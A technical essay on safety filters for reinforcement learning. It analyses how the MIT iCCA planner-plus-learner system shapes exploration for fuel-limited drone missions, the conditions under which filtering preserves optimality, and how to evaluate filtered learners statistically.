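Some filters must be removed after training, for example because the onboard computer is too slow to run them. If training takes place in simulation, where crashes do no damage, the designer may not need a filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising violations directly, with no filter during training, was the most reliable way to train agents that would later run without one. If training uses real equipment, the designer should penalise every override heavily and then test the learner without the filter in simulation.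 These tests should cover several training runs and count violations as well as successes.

Removing the filter from the MIT drones would save little time, because the test takes only a fraction of a second. It would also be risky, because iCCA's learner receives a penalty only for unsafe actions it has proposed. In a state it has never visited, its table has no penalties, so an unsafe action can have as high a value as any other.

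## How the filter changes exploration

The filter also determines which experiences the learner has. Redding and colleagues call this "bounded exploration". They compare the planner to a prior over the learner's policies, meaning a starting assumption that experience can revise.

In iCCA, exploration changes in three ways:

- The learner starts near the planner's behaviour. This wears off with experience, at a rate that depends on the designer's settings.
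- The system never executes an action that the test has just rejected, so the learner gets no data on actions that always fail the test.
- If the model is correct and deterministic, the drone only visits states from which the planner can still bring it home. The learner finds out nothing about the other states.

The last two last as long as the test stays on. The designer can adjust the first without changing what the test allows.

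### Starting from the planner's preferences

The actor-critic learner starts with a preference for the planner's actions. In the 2011 version, Geramifard and colleagues assign a positive initial preference to every state-action pair on the planner's nominal path, which is the route the drones take if everything goes as planned. All other preferences start at zero.

With a head start of 100, a temperature of 1 and four possible actions, the probability of choosing any one alternative is 1 / (e¹⁰⁰ + 3), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so it will never happen in practice. The next table shows how strongly the head start affects exploration in one state on the path. Training lasts 100,000 steps (12,500 missions of eight steps), and the preferences stay at their initial values.

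| Head start | Chance of departing from the planner's action | Departures in 12,500 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | about 6,600 |
| 4 | 5.2% | about 650 |
| 10 | 0.014% | about 2 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0 |

For n actions and a desired departure probability p, the head start should be

τ × ln[(n − 1)(1 − p) / p].

For p = 5%, this gives 4.0 with four actions and 5.7 with 16. The MIT papers use the same number for the head start and for the penalty after a rejection, but the two can differ. A designer may want a small head start, so that the learner explores, and a larger penalty.

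Exploration may not last even with a small head start, because the actor's updates also change the preferences. In the scenario with seven places, CBBA earns about 507 points per mission, and the learning rate starts at 0.01. Once the critic has learned this value, each early mission adds about 5 to the preference for the planner's first action, even if another action would earn more. The update raises the preference for any action with a positive value, so the first action to do well in a state tends to stay ahead. Many actor-critic methods avoid this by subtracting the state's average value, so that only better-than-average actions gain preference.

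Early exploration therefore happens almost entirely in states that the drones reach by accident, off the planned path. Suppose the planner sends a drone on the line to place 3 and back, and 5% of moves fail but still burn fuel. If every move succeeded, the drone would keep repeating the planned flight. A failed move leaves it with less fuel than planned at that place, which is a state off the path. All preferences there are zero, so the learner picks at random, and the test removes the moves that would strand the drone. At least one of the six planned moves fails on 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of flights.

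The MIT missions have more such accidents because a visit to a target can fail to earn its reward. The target then stays open, contrary to the plan. If the first target has a 50% chance of success, half of all missions leave the nominal path there.

The 2013 article describes the head start more loosely, as applying to state-action pairs sampled from the planner's policy, which might include states off the nominal path. If a designer gave the planner's action a head start of 100 in every state, the learner would have nowhere to explore.

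### How one rejection can rule out an action

A penalty of 100 has the opposite effect of the head start, so a single false alarm from a sampled test can make the learner permanently avoid an acceptable action.

With five simulations and a threshold of 20%, an action with a true risk of 5% passes 77% of its tests. Without a penalty, the learner loses one step to each false alarm. With a penalty of 100, a single false alarm makes the learner stop proposing the action. The chance that the action is still in use is 46% after three proposals and 8% after ten. On average, the learner drops it at the fourth or fifth proposal.

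The penalty therefore makes the test stricter over time. An action needs a true risk of about 0.14% or less to have an even chance of surviving 100 proposals, although the designer set the limit at 20%. The penalty does solve the opposite problem, in which a dangerous action eventually passes because the learner keeps proposing it. The system can get this benefit without losing good actions by keeping a running count of simulations for each pair and applying the penalty only when several hundred simulations put the risk above the threshold. Until then, it can override without a penalty.

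The program should skip the test whenever the learner and the planner propose the same action. On the nominal path the learner nearly always proposes the planner's action, and a sampled test may reject it by chance. The system then executes the same action as an override, so the drone's behaviour doesn't change, but the learner's preference for that action drops by 100. One false alarm removes the action's head start, and after a second the learner avoids the action. These chance rejections could not occur in the MIT experiments with this learner, because the planner's model treated movement as certain.

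### Handing control over state by state

The second control loop works with learners such as SARSA, which have no separate preferences to raise. It lets the planner act in unfamiliar states and hands control to the learner as they become familiar. Geramifard and colleagues compare this to a protégé who first follows a mentor's advice and later acts independently, but still asks for permission. At each step the system calculates

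knownness = min(1, count(s, aₚ) / K),

where aₚ is the planner's action in state s. The learner proposes an action with this probability, and otherwise the planner acts and the count rises by one. The constant K sets the speed of the handover, and the MIT group tried 10, 20 and 50.

The handover slows down as it proceeds, because the count rises only when the planner acts, and the planner acts less and less. When the count is c, the next increase takes K / (K − c) visits on average. Adding these up from c = 0 to K − 1 gives the expected number of visits before the learner has full control:

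K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

This assumes that the planner always chooses the same action in that state. If it alternates between two equally good actions, each has its own count, and the handover takes at least twice as long. The last column below shows 100,000 training steps divided by the number of visits needed for full control.

| K | Visits until the learner proposes half the time | Visits until full control | Most states that can reach full control |
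|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 29 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 13 | 72 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 34 | 225 | 440 |

The scenario with seven places has more than 100 million state-action pairs. Two drones that can each go to seven destinations have at most 49 joint actions, so the scenario has at least two million states. The planner therefore still chooses the actions in nearly all of them.

However, the drones never reach most of those states, and they visit the rest very unevenly. Every mission starts in the same state, so the drones visit it at least 12,500 times. As a rough approximation, suppose the missions in each state split evenly among five possible next states at each step. After n visits to a state, the planner acts there with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which gives the following values for K = 20.

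| Steps into the mission | Visits to each state | Chance that the planner still acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,500 | 0% |
| 2 | 500 | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 4 | 81% |

The learner makes the first few decisions of a mission, and the planner makes most of the later ones. This division suits drones that have to fly home at the end, since the planner already does that well. It would work less well for tasks where the best opportunities come late.

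The learner can have full control in a state without having tried every action there. With ε = 0.1, four actions and K = 20, it proposes each action other than its top-ranked one about twice in the first 100 visits to a state. With 16 joint actions, it proposes each of these alternatives once in 160 visits on average, even under full control.

The count comes from R-max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that treats a state-action pair as unknown until the learner has tried it often enough. R-max assumes that unknown pairs give the highest possible reward, so the learner seeks them out. iCCA instead uses the count to hand unfamiliar states to the planner. This is safer, but it gives the learner no reason to seek out new states.

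The two iCCA loops therefore explore in opposite kinds of states. The actor-critic learner follows the planner in the states it visits most and acts at random in unfamiliar ones, where only the test protects it. The knownness loop follows the planner in unfamiliar states and experiments in familiar ones. If the test is unreliable, the knownness loop seems the better choice, because the drones take risks only in states where the planner has acted several times.

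In the windy grid, SARSA in the knownness loop learned faster than the actor-critic loop. Geramifard and colleagues think the knownness loop explores better, and they also point out that an actor-critic learner has to learn a policy as well as value estimates. The second explanation has more support, because SARSA also beat the actor-critic learner when neither had a planner or a test.

### When a filter leaves the optimum unchanged

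A filter that removes actions might also remove the best policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, gives conditions under which this does not happen.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. In a state in Ω, an action is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω. A filter φ turns each proposal a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a). The theorem requires a "perfect" filter, which meets two conditions in every state in Ω:

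1. The executed action is always safe.
2. If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Training must also start in Ω, rewards must be bounded, and the environment and filter must not change over time. The learner treats the filter as part of the environment, so it attributes whatever happens next to its proposed action.

The proof compares two problems. In the first, the learner may choose only safe actions. In the second, it may propose anything, and the filter corrects it. For a given estimate V of the value of later states, the best value in each problem is

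- safe actions only: max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) after a]
- any proposal, filtered: max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(s′) after φ(s, a)].

The filter executes only safe actions, by the first condition, and the learner can get any safe action by proposing it, by the second. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same set of executed actions and are equal. Because γ is below 1, repeating this calculation converges to a unique set of values, which is the same for both problems. A learner that finds the best policy in the filtered problem will therefore match the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on.

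At place 3 with 3 units of fuel, for example, the filter removes two of the three actions, but no safe policy would take either of them.

The theorem is about what is possible in the limit, and the learning algorithm still needs its usual conditions, including enough visits to every relevant pair. A softmax learner with a head start of 100 gives every action a positive probability, but it would not try the alternatives on the nominal path within any realistic time.

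The certainty requirement also limits what the theorem guarantees. If 5% of moves fail and burn fuel, Ω on the line contains only the base; the same problem affects Hans and colleagues' guarantee. The theorem then guarantees only the best result among policies that never take off. iCCA allows flights by accepting some risk, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### How a cautious planner lowers the optimum

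iCCA's filter can fall short of perfect even when the model is correct and every move succeeds. Its test accepts a proposal only if this particular planner can bring the drone home afterwards. There may be another way home that the planner would not take.

Suppose the planner always flies the drone back along the line with its radar on, which doubles the fuel for each move to 2 units, while the learner may fly with the radar off. Because the return trip now takes twice as much fuel, the number of recoverable combinations of place and fuel falls from 35 to 25 out of 45.

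The drone starts with 8 units of fuel. A target at place 4 is worth 20 points, one at place 2 is worth 7, and each unit of fuel used subtracts a point. Without the radar, the drone can visit both targets on one flight to place 4 and back, for 20 + 7 − 8 = 19 points. But at place 3 it would have 5 units left and the planner would need 6, so the test rejects the move to place 3. The learner can then earn at most 7 − 4 = 3 points, by visiting only place 2. It loses 16 points with no gain in safety, and more training cannot recover them.

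A planner that switches off the radar when fuel is short would solve this. Conservative CBBA similarly releases reserved fuel to a drone that has no other feasible plan. A planner can therefore plan cautiously without restricting the learner, provided it can still find a way home from difficult states.

The risk threshold also affects how much the learner can explore. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent may slip into lava. The threshold determines how far the shield keeps the agent from the lava, so the agent has to take a longer route if the shortest one runs too close.

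iCCA's SARSA loop can lose reward in another way, because it credits executed actions while the theorem's learner credits proposals. Take the drone with the radar at place 2 with 4 units and no targets left. Flying home with the radar off costs 2 points and passes the test. Waiting and flying outward both fail it, but their estimates stay at zero, so the learner keeps proposing them and the planner flies the drone home with the radar on for 4 points. The learner may have a correct estimate for the cheaper flight and still hardly ever use it.

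If the system credited outcomes to the proposed actions, the estimates for waiting and flying outward would fall to about −3, the result of one move by the planner and one by the learner. The learner would then choose the flight with the higher return. Masking the rejected actions would have the same effect. The actor-critic loop's penalty also stops the learner from proposing rejected actions, apart from the false alarms described above.

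### Why filtered learners often learn faster

A learner that keeps crashing sees little of the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) measured this on six grid tasks in which the agent could not observe the full state. In a maze with traps, an agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, a random agent reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore found the reward from the start, while the unshielded one mostly received penalties.

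Penalties can also make an agent overly cautious. In another task, the agent had to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. An unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots could not reach. It earned about −100 points, while the best policy earned 991.

The shield by Carr and colleagues prevents crashes and also blocks harmless dead ends from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. iCCA's test blocks only routes to constrained states, so a drone may waste a whole mission at the base without failing the test.

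The benefit depends on how likely accidents are without the shield. In a task called Evade, the agent had to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. The shield improved learning only slightly, because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely. A random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, so most episodes still ended without a reward. Because iCCA's planner pursues targets, it also guides where the agent goes, which a shield alone does not do.

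Carr and colleagues also found that when they let the agent see the full state, it quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Because iCCA assumes full observation, these results may overstate how much its test would help in problems of that size, though the MIT problems are much larger.

The experiments that accompany the theorem show the same dependence on the task. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car with 40 or more sensor readings on two tasks. One of their filters simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy for up to 100 steps, and accepts the action if the car stops safely. This test is similar to iCCA's, and no run with this filter had a safety violation.

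In the Circle task, the car earned more by driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. It learned much faster with the filter than without it and reached a higher final return. In the Goal task, the car often had a clear path to its goal, and the filter saved less time. The comparison learner's episode ended whenever it hit something, so it lost experience to collisions that the filter would have prevented. A constrained learning method did much worse on the Goal task within the training budget but caught up when it trained for longer.

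### What the faster learning costs

A filter can reduce the number of training steps but increase computing time. On the simulated quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that agents trained with a filter needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than those trained without one. With their full set of changes, including a penalty for corrections, each step took five times as long. At those rates, the filtered agents would need about twice as much computing time. In a more detailed and slower simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time for each step. For real drones, where a step takes seconds of flight, the number of steps matters more than computing time.

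Part of that gain came from starting each episode in a state where the filter could find a safe plan. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this change separately and found that it greatly sped up learning. The MIT drones already start every mission at the base with enough fuel, so iCCA cannot gain anything more from this change.

Building the filter can also take more data than it saves. The backup policy for the simulated car needed two million training steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for learning either task, though a designer can reuse it for other tasks with the same car and dangers. There may also be too little data to build a shield at all. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty about the transitions that no shield could meet the safety requirement. A fixed model avoids the need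 for this data if the designer already has a good one.

A shield built from data can also limit its own improvement, because the actions it blocks supply no new data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield every 1,000 episodes and treats whether some unshielded exploration helps as a separate experimental question. Because iCCA's model is fixed, neither the blocked actions nor anything the drones experience can affect later tests.

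### Separating the planner's head start from the test

A filter can help even when the learner does not explore. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields to learners that train on a fixed set of recorded data. Shielded and unshielded learners performed about equally well with large datasets, but the shielded ones reached that level with less data. On the Pac-Man benchmark, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The shield supplied knowledge about danger that the learner would otherwise have had to learn from the data. In these benchmarks, every unsafe state had a negative reward and no safe state did, so the shield never had to block a rewarding action.

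For iCCA, it is harder to tell what caused the faster learning, because its actor-critic learner had both a head start from the planner and a safety test, which the learner on its own lacked. In the windy grid, the learner in iCCA overtook the planner after 6,000 steps, while the same learner on its own had not done so after 10,000. In the scenario with ten places, iCCA was ahead of CBBA after about 10,000 steps.

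In the ten-place scenario, the head start may account for much of the difference. Geramifard and colleagues found that the actor-critic learner on its own had not learned a sensible policy there after 100,000 steps. The test alone would have kept the drones from running out of fuel but would not have identified which of nine billion combinations of state and action were worth trying. Two more runs would settle the question, one with the head start and no test, and one with the test and no head start.

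## Measuring whether the filtered learner is safer and better

The MIT group tested the fixed-model loops only in simulation, on the windy grid (GridWorld-1) and two drone missions. Each experiment compared the planner alone, a learner alone and the two combined in iCCA.

### The windy grid

In GridWorld-1, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for entering a danger cell, and -0.001 for every other move. Because the planner's model leaves out the wind, the safety test rejects only proposals aimed straight into a danger cell.

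Geramifard and colleagues trained each learner for 10,000 steps and measured its current best policy every 1,000 steps. The actor-critic learner overtook the planner only when it was part of iCCA. The returns below come from the data behind the 2011 figures, with 60 runs for each learner.

| Method | Return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| actor-critic alone | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| planner | 0.28 | – |
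| SARSA alone | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| actor-critic in iCCA | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| optimal policy | 0.77 | – |
| SARSA in iCCA | 0.79 | 0.07 |

SARSA in iCCA finished slightly above the optimum only by chance. SARSA without the planner or the test did as well as the actor-critic learner with both, so on this small problem the choice of learner mattered about as much as the filter.

These returns don't fit the published success rates of 29% for the planner and 80% for the optimal policy. If every mission ends at the goal or in a danger cell, and later rewards count in full, a 29% success rate gives a return of about −0.42. The planner's return of 0.28 needs about 65% successes and 35% crashes, a difference of roughly 29 points. The same calculation for the optimal policy gives 90% successes and 10% crashes, a difference of 80 points. The published percentages therefore seem to be success rates minus crash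 rates. If so, the planner succeeds much more often than 29% of the time, although the optimal policy still crashes far less often.

### The two drone missions

The larger experiments used two drones and either seven places (UAV 7-2) or ten (UAV 10-2). Redding and colleagues trained the actor-critic learner for 100,000 steps, with 60 runs in the smaller mission and 30 in the larger. They estimated the planner's return from 10,000 missions. Standard errors are in brackets.

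| Method | Return in UAV 7-2 | Return in UAV 10-2 |
|---|---|---|
| optimal policy | 635 | too large to compute |
| actor-critic in iCCA | 567 (25) | 993 (32) |
| planner (CBBA) | 507 (1.6) | 884 (0.9) |
| actor-critic alone | 245 (77) | −428 (79) |

In UAV 7-2, iCCA closed 47% of the gap between the planner and the optimum. In UAV 10-2, it earned 12% more than the planner. Moves always succeeded in both missions, as the safety test assumed, so by the earlier proof the filtered drones could not run out of fuel. These experiments are therefore evidence about return, but for safety they only check that the program works correctly.

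The advantage over the planner may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Redding and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning-rate settings for each learner and reported the best one, while the planner had nothing to tune. If all nine were equally good, the best average would exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors through luck. That is 37 points of iCCA's 60-point lead in UAV 7-2 and 48 points of its 109-point lead in UAV 10-2. This is the worst case, and it applies only if the final results came from the same runs as the search. Running the chosen settings again on fresh runs would remove this possible bias.

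The results also reflect the learner's head start from the planner, as explained in the previous section, so they can't be credited to the safety test alone.

### A test with failures the model leaves out

In 2011, Geramifard and colleagues made the seven-place mission harder. Each move had a 5% chance of failing while still burning fuel, which the fixed model did not include. Missions lasted 10 steps instead of 8, and the penalty for losing a drone or returning late was 800 points. Both outcomes count as crashes in the next table, which shows results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over 60 runs for each learner and 10,000 missions for the planner.

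| Method | Crash rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| actor-critic alone | 93% | −139 |
| SARSA alone | 92% | −145 |
| planner (CBBA) | 26% | 451 |
| actor-critic in iCCA | 20% | 518 |
| SARSA in iCCA | 18% | 585 |

Filtered SARSA crashes far less often than SARSA alone, but an operator could already lower the crash rate to 26% by running only the planner. The learner and the filter together account for at most the remaining 8 points of the reduction. A more cautious planner would be much safer than any method in the table. The conservative version of CBBA described earlier crashed in only 0.2% of missions.

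Even the 8-point improvement is uncertain. Filtered SARSA crashed in 11 out of 60 missions, and the standard error is consistent with each trained learner having flown one final mission. If filtered SARSA had the same crash rate as the planner, 60 missions would still produce 11 or fewer crashes about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its crash rate runs from about 11% to 30%, which includes the planner's rate. The 2013 article calls the improvement "not statistically significant", but the 2011 paper omits this qualification.

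About 220 missions would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Flying them would have added little to the roughly 10,000 missions each learner had already flown in training. The missions could include several per learner, provided the analysis accounts for the similarity between missions flown by the same learner.

The evidence for a gain in return is stronger. Filtered SARSA earned 134 points more than the planner, about three standard errors. For the actor-critic learner the gain was 67 points, or one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

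The size of the reported gains also depends on which estimate of the planner's performance is used. The data contain a second estimate, apparently from 100 missions, with a crash rate of 24% and a return of 474. In 2011, Geramifard and colleagues reported that filtered SARSA improved return by 30% and optimality by 7%. The 30% is based on a planner return of 451, and the 7% on 474. Using 451 for both would make the gain in optimality between 8 and 9 points.

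### Two scales called "optimality"

For UAV 7-2 without movement failures, optimality is the return divided by the optimal return, although the caption in the 2013 article describes the figures as scaled between the worst and best policies. iCCA scores 567 / 635, or 89%.

The test with movement failures does use such a scale:

optimality = (return − worst return) / (optimal return − worst return).

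The worst return is −816 and the optimal one is 748.7, a range of 1,564.7. SARSA alone has a return of −145, which is 671 above the worst, so it scores 671 / 1,564.7, or 43%. A team that never left the base would have a return of 0 and count as 52% optimal. The next table applies both scales to the same returns.

| Method | Return | Rescaled | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA alone | −145 | 43% | −19% |
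| drones stay at the base | 0 | 52% | 0% |
| planner (CBBA) | 451 | 81% | 60% |
| SARSA in iCCA | 585 | 90% | 78% |

Both scales are valid, but scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other. The crash penalty widens the range of returns, so rescaling makes bad policies look acceptable and shrinks the differences between good ones. Raw returns, shown beside those of the planner and of a team that stays at the base, are easier to interpret than rescaled ones.

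### What a judge should ask for

The iCCA papers measure the policy at the end of training, which leaves most questions about safe learning open. Five measurements would answer them.

| Measurement | What to record | In the fixed-model iCCA papers |
|---|---|---|
| failures during training | every failed mission from the first step | not reported |
| override rate over time | rejected proposals divided by all proposals | not reported |
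| failure rate against the planner alone | both on the same set of missions | 18% against 26%, from few missions |
| return with the filter on and off | the same trained learner, tested both ways | filter on only |
| audit of rejected actions | how many were in fact safe | not reported |

### Failures during training

The crash rates above were measured on the final policy, without random exploration and with the filter still on, so they exclude crashes during training. In the test with movement failures, the 100,000 training steps make up at least 10,000 missions. Even if the learner had crashed at its final rate of 18% from the start, about 1,800 missions would have failed. At the planner's rate, about 2,600 would have failed, and no operator of real drones could afford either loss.

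Newer studies do count these failures. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* plots the running total of safety violations against training steps. The total stays at zero with the backup-simulating filter described earlier. It rises with a filter that needs less computation and relies on a learned value estimate, though much less than it does without a filter.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counted falls by three simulated walking robots. When a robot left a defined safe region, a separate recovery controller took over and tried to return it to a standing position. The next table gives the number of falls over the whole of training, averaged over ten runs each. The constrained learners have no recovery controller and treat each fall as a cost with an upper limit.

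| Robot | PPO alone | PPO with recovery | Better of two constrained learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 9 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 838 |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 12,859 |

The recovery controller cut falls by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with PPO alone. On the first two robots, a constrained learner fell about as rarely but earned less reward. On Ant, for instance, the learner with recovery scored 2,698, while the constrained learner with the fewest falls scored 1,153. The recovery controller was clearly better on both falls and reward only on the Go1.

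A low number of falls can also mean that the learner has learned nothing, because a robot that stands still never falls. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also report the number of falls before the learner first reaches a set reward and stays there. For drones, the equivalent would be the number of drones lost before the learner reliably gets more reward than the planner.

It also helps to record which component was in control when each failure began. On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall. In the MIT test with movement failures, evaluators could use a similar log to see whether the drones crashed after accepted proposals or while the planner was flying them. An accepted proposal that used up the spare fuel should count against the learner even if the planner was in control when the drone later crashed.

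The count must include the backup's training if that happens on real equipment. Daneshmand and colleagues' headline figures assume a recovery controller already exists. iCCA has an advantage here because CBBA needs no training.

Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. In a hardware demonstration in *FAITH* (2026), a robot has to stay out of a forbidden region while someone pushes it. When the push is too hard, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the region, protecting its head and hands. *SafeExplorer* would have counted this fall as a failure.

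### Override rate over time

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of steps at which the executed action differs from the proposal by more than a small tolerance. The paper also reports the violation rate, the share of steps spent outside the safe set. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the filtered learner had no violations at the final checkpoint and the unfiltered one violated the limits on 23% of steps. Their returns were almost equal. Each result is an average of three runs.

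In iCCA's knownness loop, the override rate should be the share of the learner's proposals that the test rejects, not a share of all steps. Suppose that early in training the learner proposes 10 actions in 100 steps and the test rejects 3. Later it proposes 90 in 100 steps and the test rejects 9. The share of proposals rejected falls from 30% to 10%, which correctly reflects the learner's progress, while overrides as a share of steps rise from 3% to 9%.

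A falling rate of filter interventions is usually a good sign. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) compares three training episodes of a drifting car. In the early episode, the filter changes the learner's steering heavily, but the car still strays so far from its path that the episode is cut short. In the late episode, the learner steers more smoothly and the filter has less to correct. Three episodes can only illustrate the trend, and a plot over all of training would be stronger evidence.

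But the rate can also fall because iCCA's penalty has made the learner give up safe actions after false alarms, so a low rate is a poor target in itself.

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal between obstacles, with and without a reward term that discourages corrections by the filter. On new maps that resembled the training maps, the term raised the success rate from 95.6% to 98.8%. On the least familiar maps, it lowered the success rate from 76.2% to 61.4% and raised the failure rate from 20.6% to 38.6%.

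The Koopman paper also reports how often the filter has to relax its safety condition because no action satisfies it. The corresponding figure for iCCA is how often the planner's action would fail the safety test. iCCA executes that action without testing it, so an override offers the least protection on steps where the action would fail.

### The planner as the baseline

The comparison with the planner should use the same starting states and, in simulation, the same sequence of random events. If both teams face the same failed moves, luck accounts for less of the difference between their results, so fewer missions are needed to show a difference.

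Small samples are a bigger problem on hardware. With no failures in 60 missions, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. Cinun and Hu tested their method on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 30 trials on each of two maps. The robot reached the goal 22 times on the first map and 23 times on the second. With the best competing method, it reached the goal 19 and 5 times. The difference on the second map is far too large to be chance, but the difference on the first could easily be.

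These hardware results also give only success rates, so a robot that hit an obstacle counts the same as one that ran out of time. Evaluating a safety filter requires separating these two failures, as Cinun and Hu do in simulation.

Their backup brings the robot to a stop, so running it alone would be safe but would accomplish nothing. iCCA's planner, CBBA, can carry out the whole mission by itself, which makes it a much more demanding baseline. If a filtered learner earns more reward than CBBA but crashes more often, the operator should see both the reward and the crash rate before accepting that tradeoff.

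### Return with the filter on and off

Testing a trained learner with and without its filter separates what it has learned from what the filter still corrects. On the training maps, Cinun and Hu's robot failed 0.3% of the time with the filter and 4.9% without it, so the learner had become fairly safe by itself, and the filter removed most of the remaining failures. For a learner trained with a simpler filter that considers only the current state, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 8.0% to 20.7%.

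Daneshmand and colleagues ran the same test on Ant. Without the recovery controller, their learner averaged a reward of 3,124, compared with 299 for ordinary PPO, and had about a tenth as many falls.

Both tests should include missions unlike those in training. With its filter on, Cinun and Hu's robot failed in 0.3% of trials on the training maps and 38.6% on the least familiar maps. A comparable test for the MIT drones would move the targets or change the fuel supply after training. The test without the filter should be run in a simulator.

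### An audit of rejected actions

None of these figures measures whether the filter rejected the right actions. Checking that requires a log of each proposal with the state, the estimated risk and the planner's action. The designer then takes a sample of rejected proposals and replays each one many times in the most accurate simulator available, with the planner in control after the proposed action. A rejected proposal was a false alarm if its simulated risk is below the threshold.

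Suppose a learner makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 have a true risk of 5% and 100 a true risk of 40%. The test uses five simulations and a threshold of 20%.

| | Test accepts | Test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 proposals with 5% risk | 696 | 204 |
| 100 proposals with 40% risk | 8 | 92 |

The override rate is about 30%, but 69% of the rejections were false alarms, so the rate overstates how often the learner proposes actions that are too risky. An audit that replays 100 rejected proposals would be enough to show this, and to show that the test needs more simulations. Misses are harder to find, because only 8 of the 704 accepted proposals are too risky, and a sample of 100 would contain about one.

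The replay needs a more accurate model than the filter's own. In the MIT test with movement failures, replaying proposals in the planner's model would have repeated the error the audit was meant to find. Geramifard and colleagues could have audited every decision because they had the true simulator, which included the 5% failures. Nobody has such a simulator for real drones, so the designer has to build one from flight records or accept that the audit will miss some errors.

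For small problems, the designer can compute an ideal filter and compare its results with those of the filter in use. *FAITH* does this for a learned filter and finds that it comes close to an analytical reference. The designer should also compare the two filters' decisions state by state, because filters that reject different actions can still yield similar returns.

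## When the fixed model is wrong

When an audit shows that the safety test made a wrong decision, the cause may be too few simulations or a wrong model. Running more simulations fixes only the first problem. To tell the two apart, the designer can rerun a logged proposal with a thousand simulations in the test's own model. If the decision changes, the error came from sampling. If the decision stays the same and a better simulator or the real drone contradicts it, the model is wrong.

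If the model is too optimistic, the test accepts some actions that are unsafe in the real environment (misses), and if it is too pessimistic, the test rejects some that are safe (false alarms).

### How each error shows in the logs

Errors in the model show up in the flight logs long before a crash. If every move succeeds in the model, a log entry in which the drone burned a unit of fuel and stayed at place 2 contradicts it. If moves actually fail 5% of the time, a flight of ten moves has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of containing at least one such entry. Most of these failures do no harm because the drone has fuel to spare, so a designer who looks only at crashes ignores most of the evidence.

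False alarms are harder to see, because the system never executes the rejected action and so can't observe that it was safe. Geramifard and colleagues point out that an overestimated risk can hold back learning in a whole region of states for this reason. Indirect signs of false alarms are that rejections keep clustering in the same states however long training lasts, and that executed actions go better than the model predicts. If the model assumes that 40% of moves fail but the log contains 5 failures in 100 moves, the model probably overstates the risk of the rejected moves too, as long as failures there have the same cause.

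The same model can cause both errors. Suppose 20% of moves fail in windy places and none fail elsewhere, but the model uses the average of 10% everywhere. The test then accepts too many actions in windy places and rejects too many elsewhere.

### How far the risk estimate can be off

The size of the error depends on how wrong the model is at each step and how many steps the test simulates. Let η be the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of next states and the true one. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each next state. If the model gives a move a 100% chance of success and the true chance is 95%, the distance is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05.

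Now imagine the same flight twice, once in the model and once in reality, starting in the same state with the same proposed action. It is always possible to draw the two next states jointly so that they differ with a probability of at most η. While they agree, the planner chooses the same action in both, so the next step again starts from a common state. The two flights agree for all H steps with a probability of at least (1 − η)ᴴ, and flights that agree throughout have the same outcome. Therefore

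|risk under the model − true risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ ≤ Hη.

The sampling error of the test comes on top of this.

The error reaches the first of these limits on the trip to place 4 and back with no spare fuel, where the risk is zero under a model without failures but 34% in reality. The simpler limit Hη is 40%. The error is usually much smaller, and one spare unit of fuel reduces it to 7%.

The limit is looser for teams because one agent's failure is enough to make the model mispredict the joint next state. If two drones move at once and each move independently has a 5% chance of failing, the model mispredicts that state 9.75% of the time. Over ten steps, the limit is 64%, the chance of at least one misprediction. In the MIT missions with unmodelled failures, the ordinary planner crashed 26% of the time.

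Spare fuel is a better safety margin here than the bound, because it covers the particular failure that the model leaves out. Using the bound as a margin would mean accepting a proposal only if its estimated risk is below ψ − Hη. With ψ = 0.2, H = 8 and η = 0.05, that threshold is −0.2, so the test would reject every proposal.

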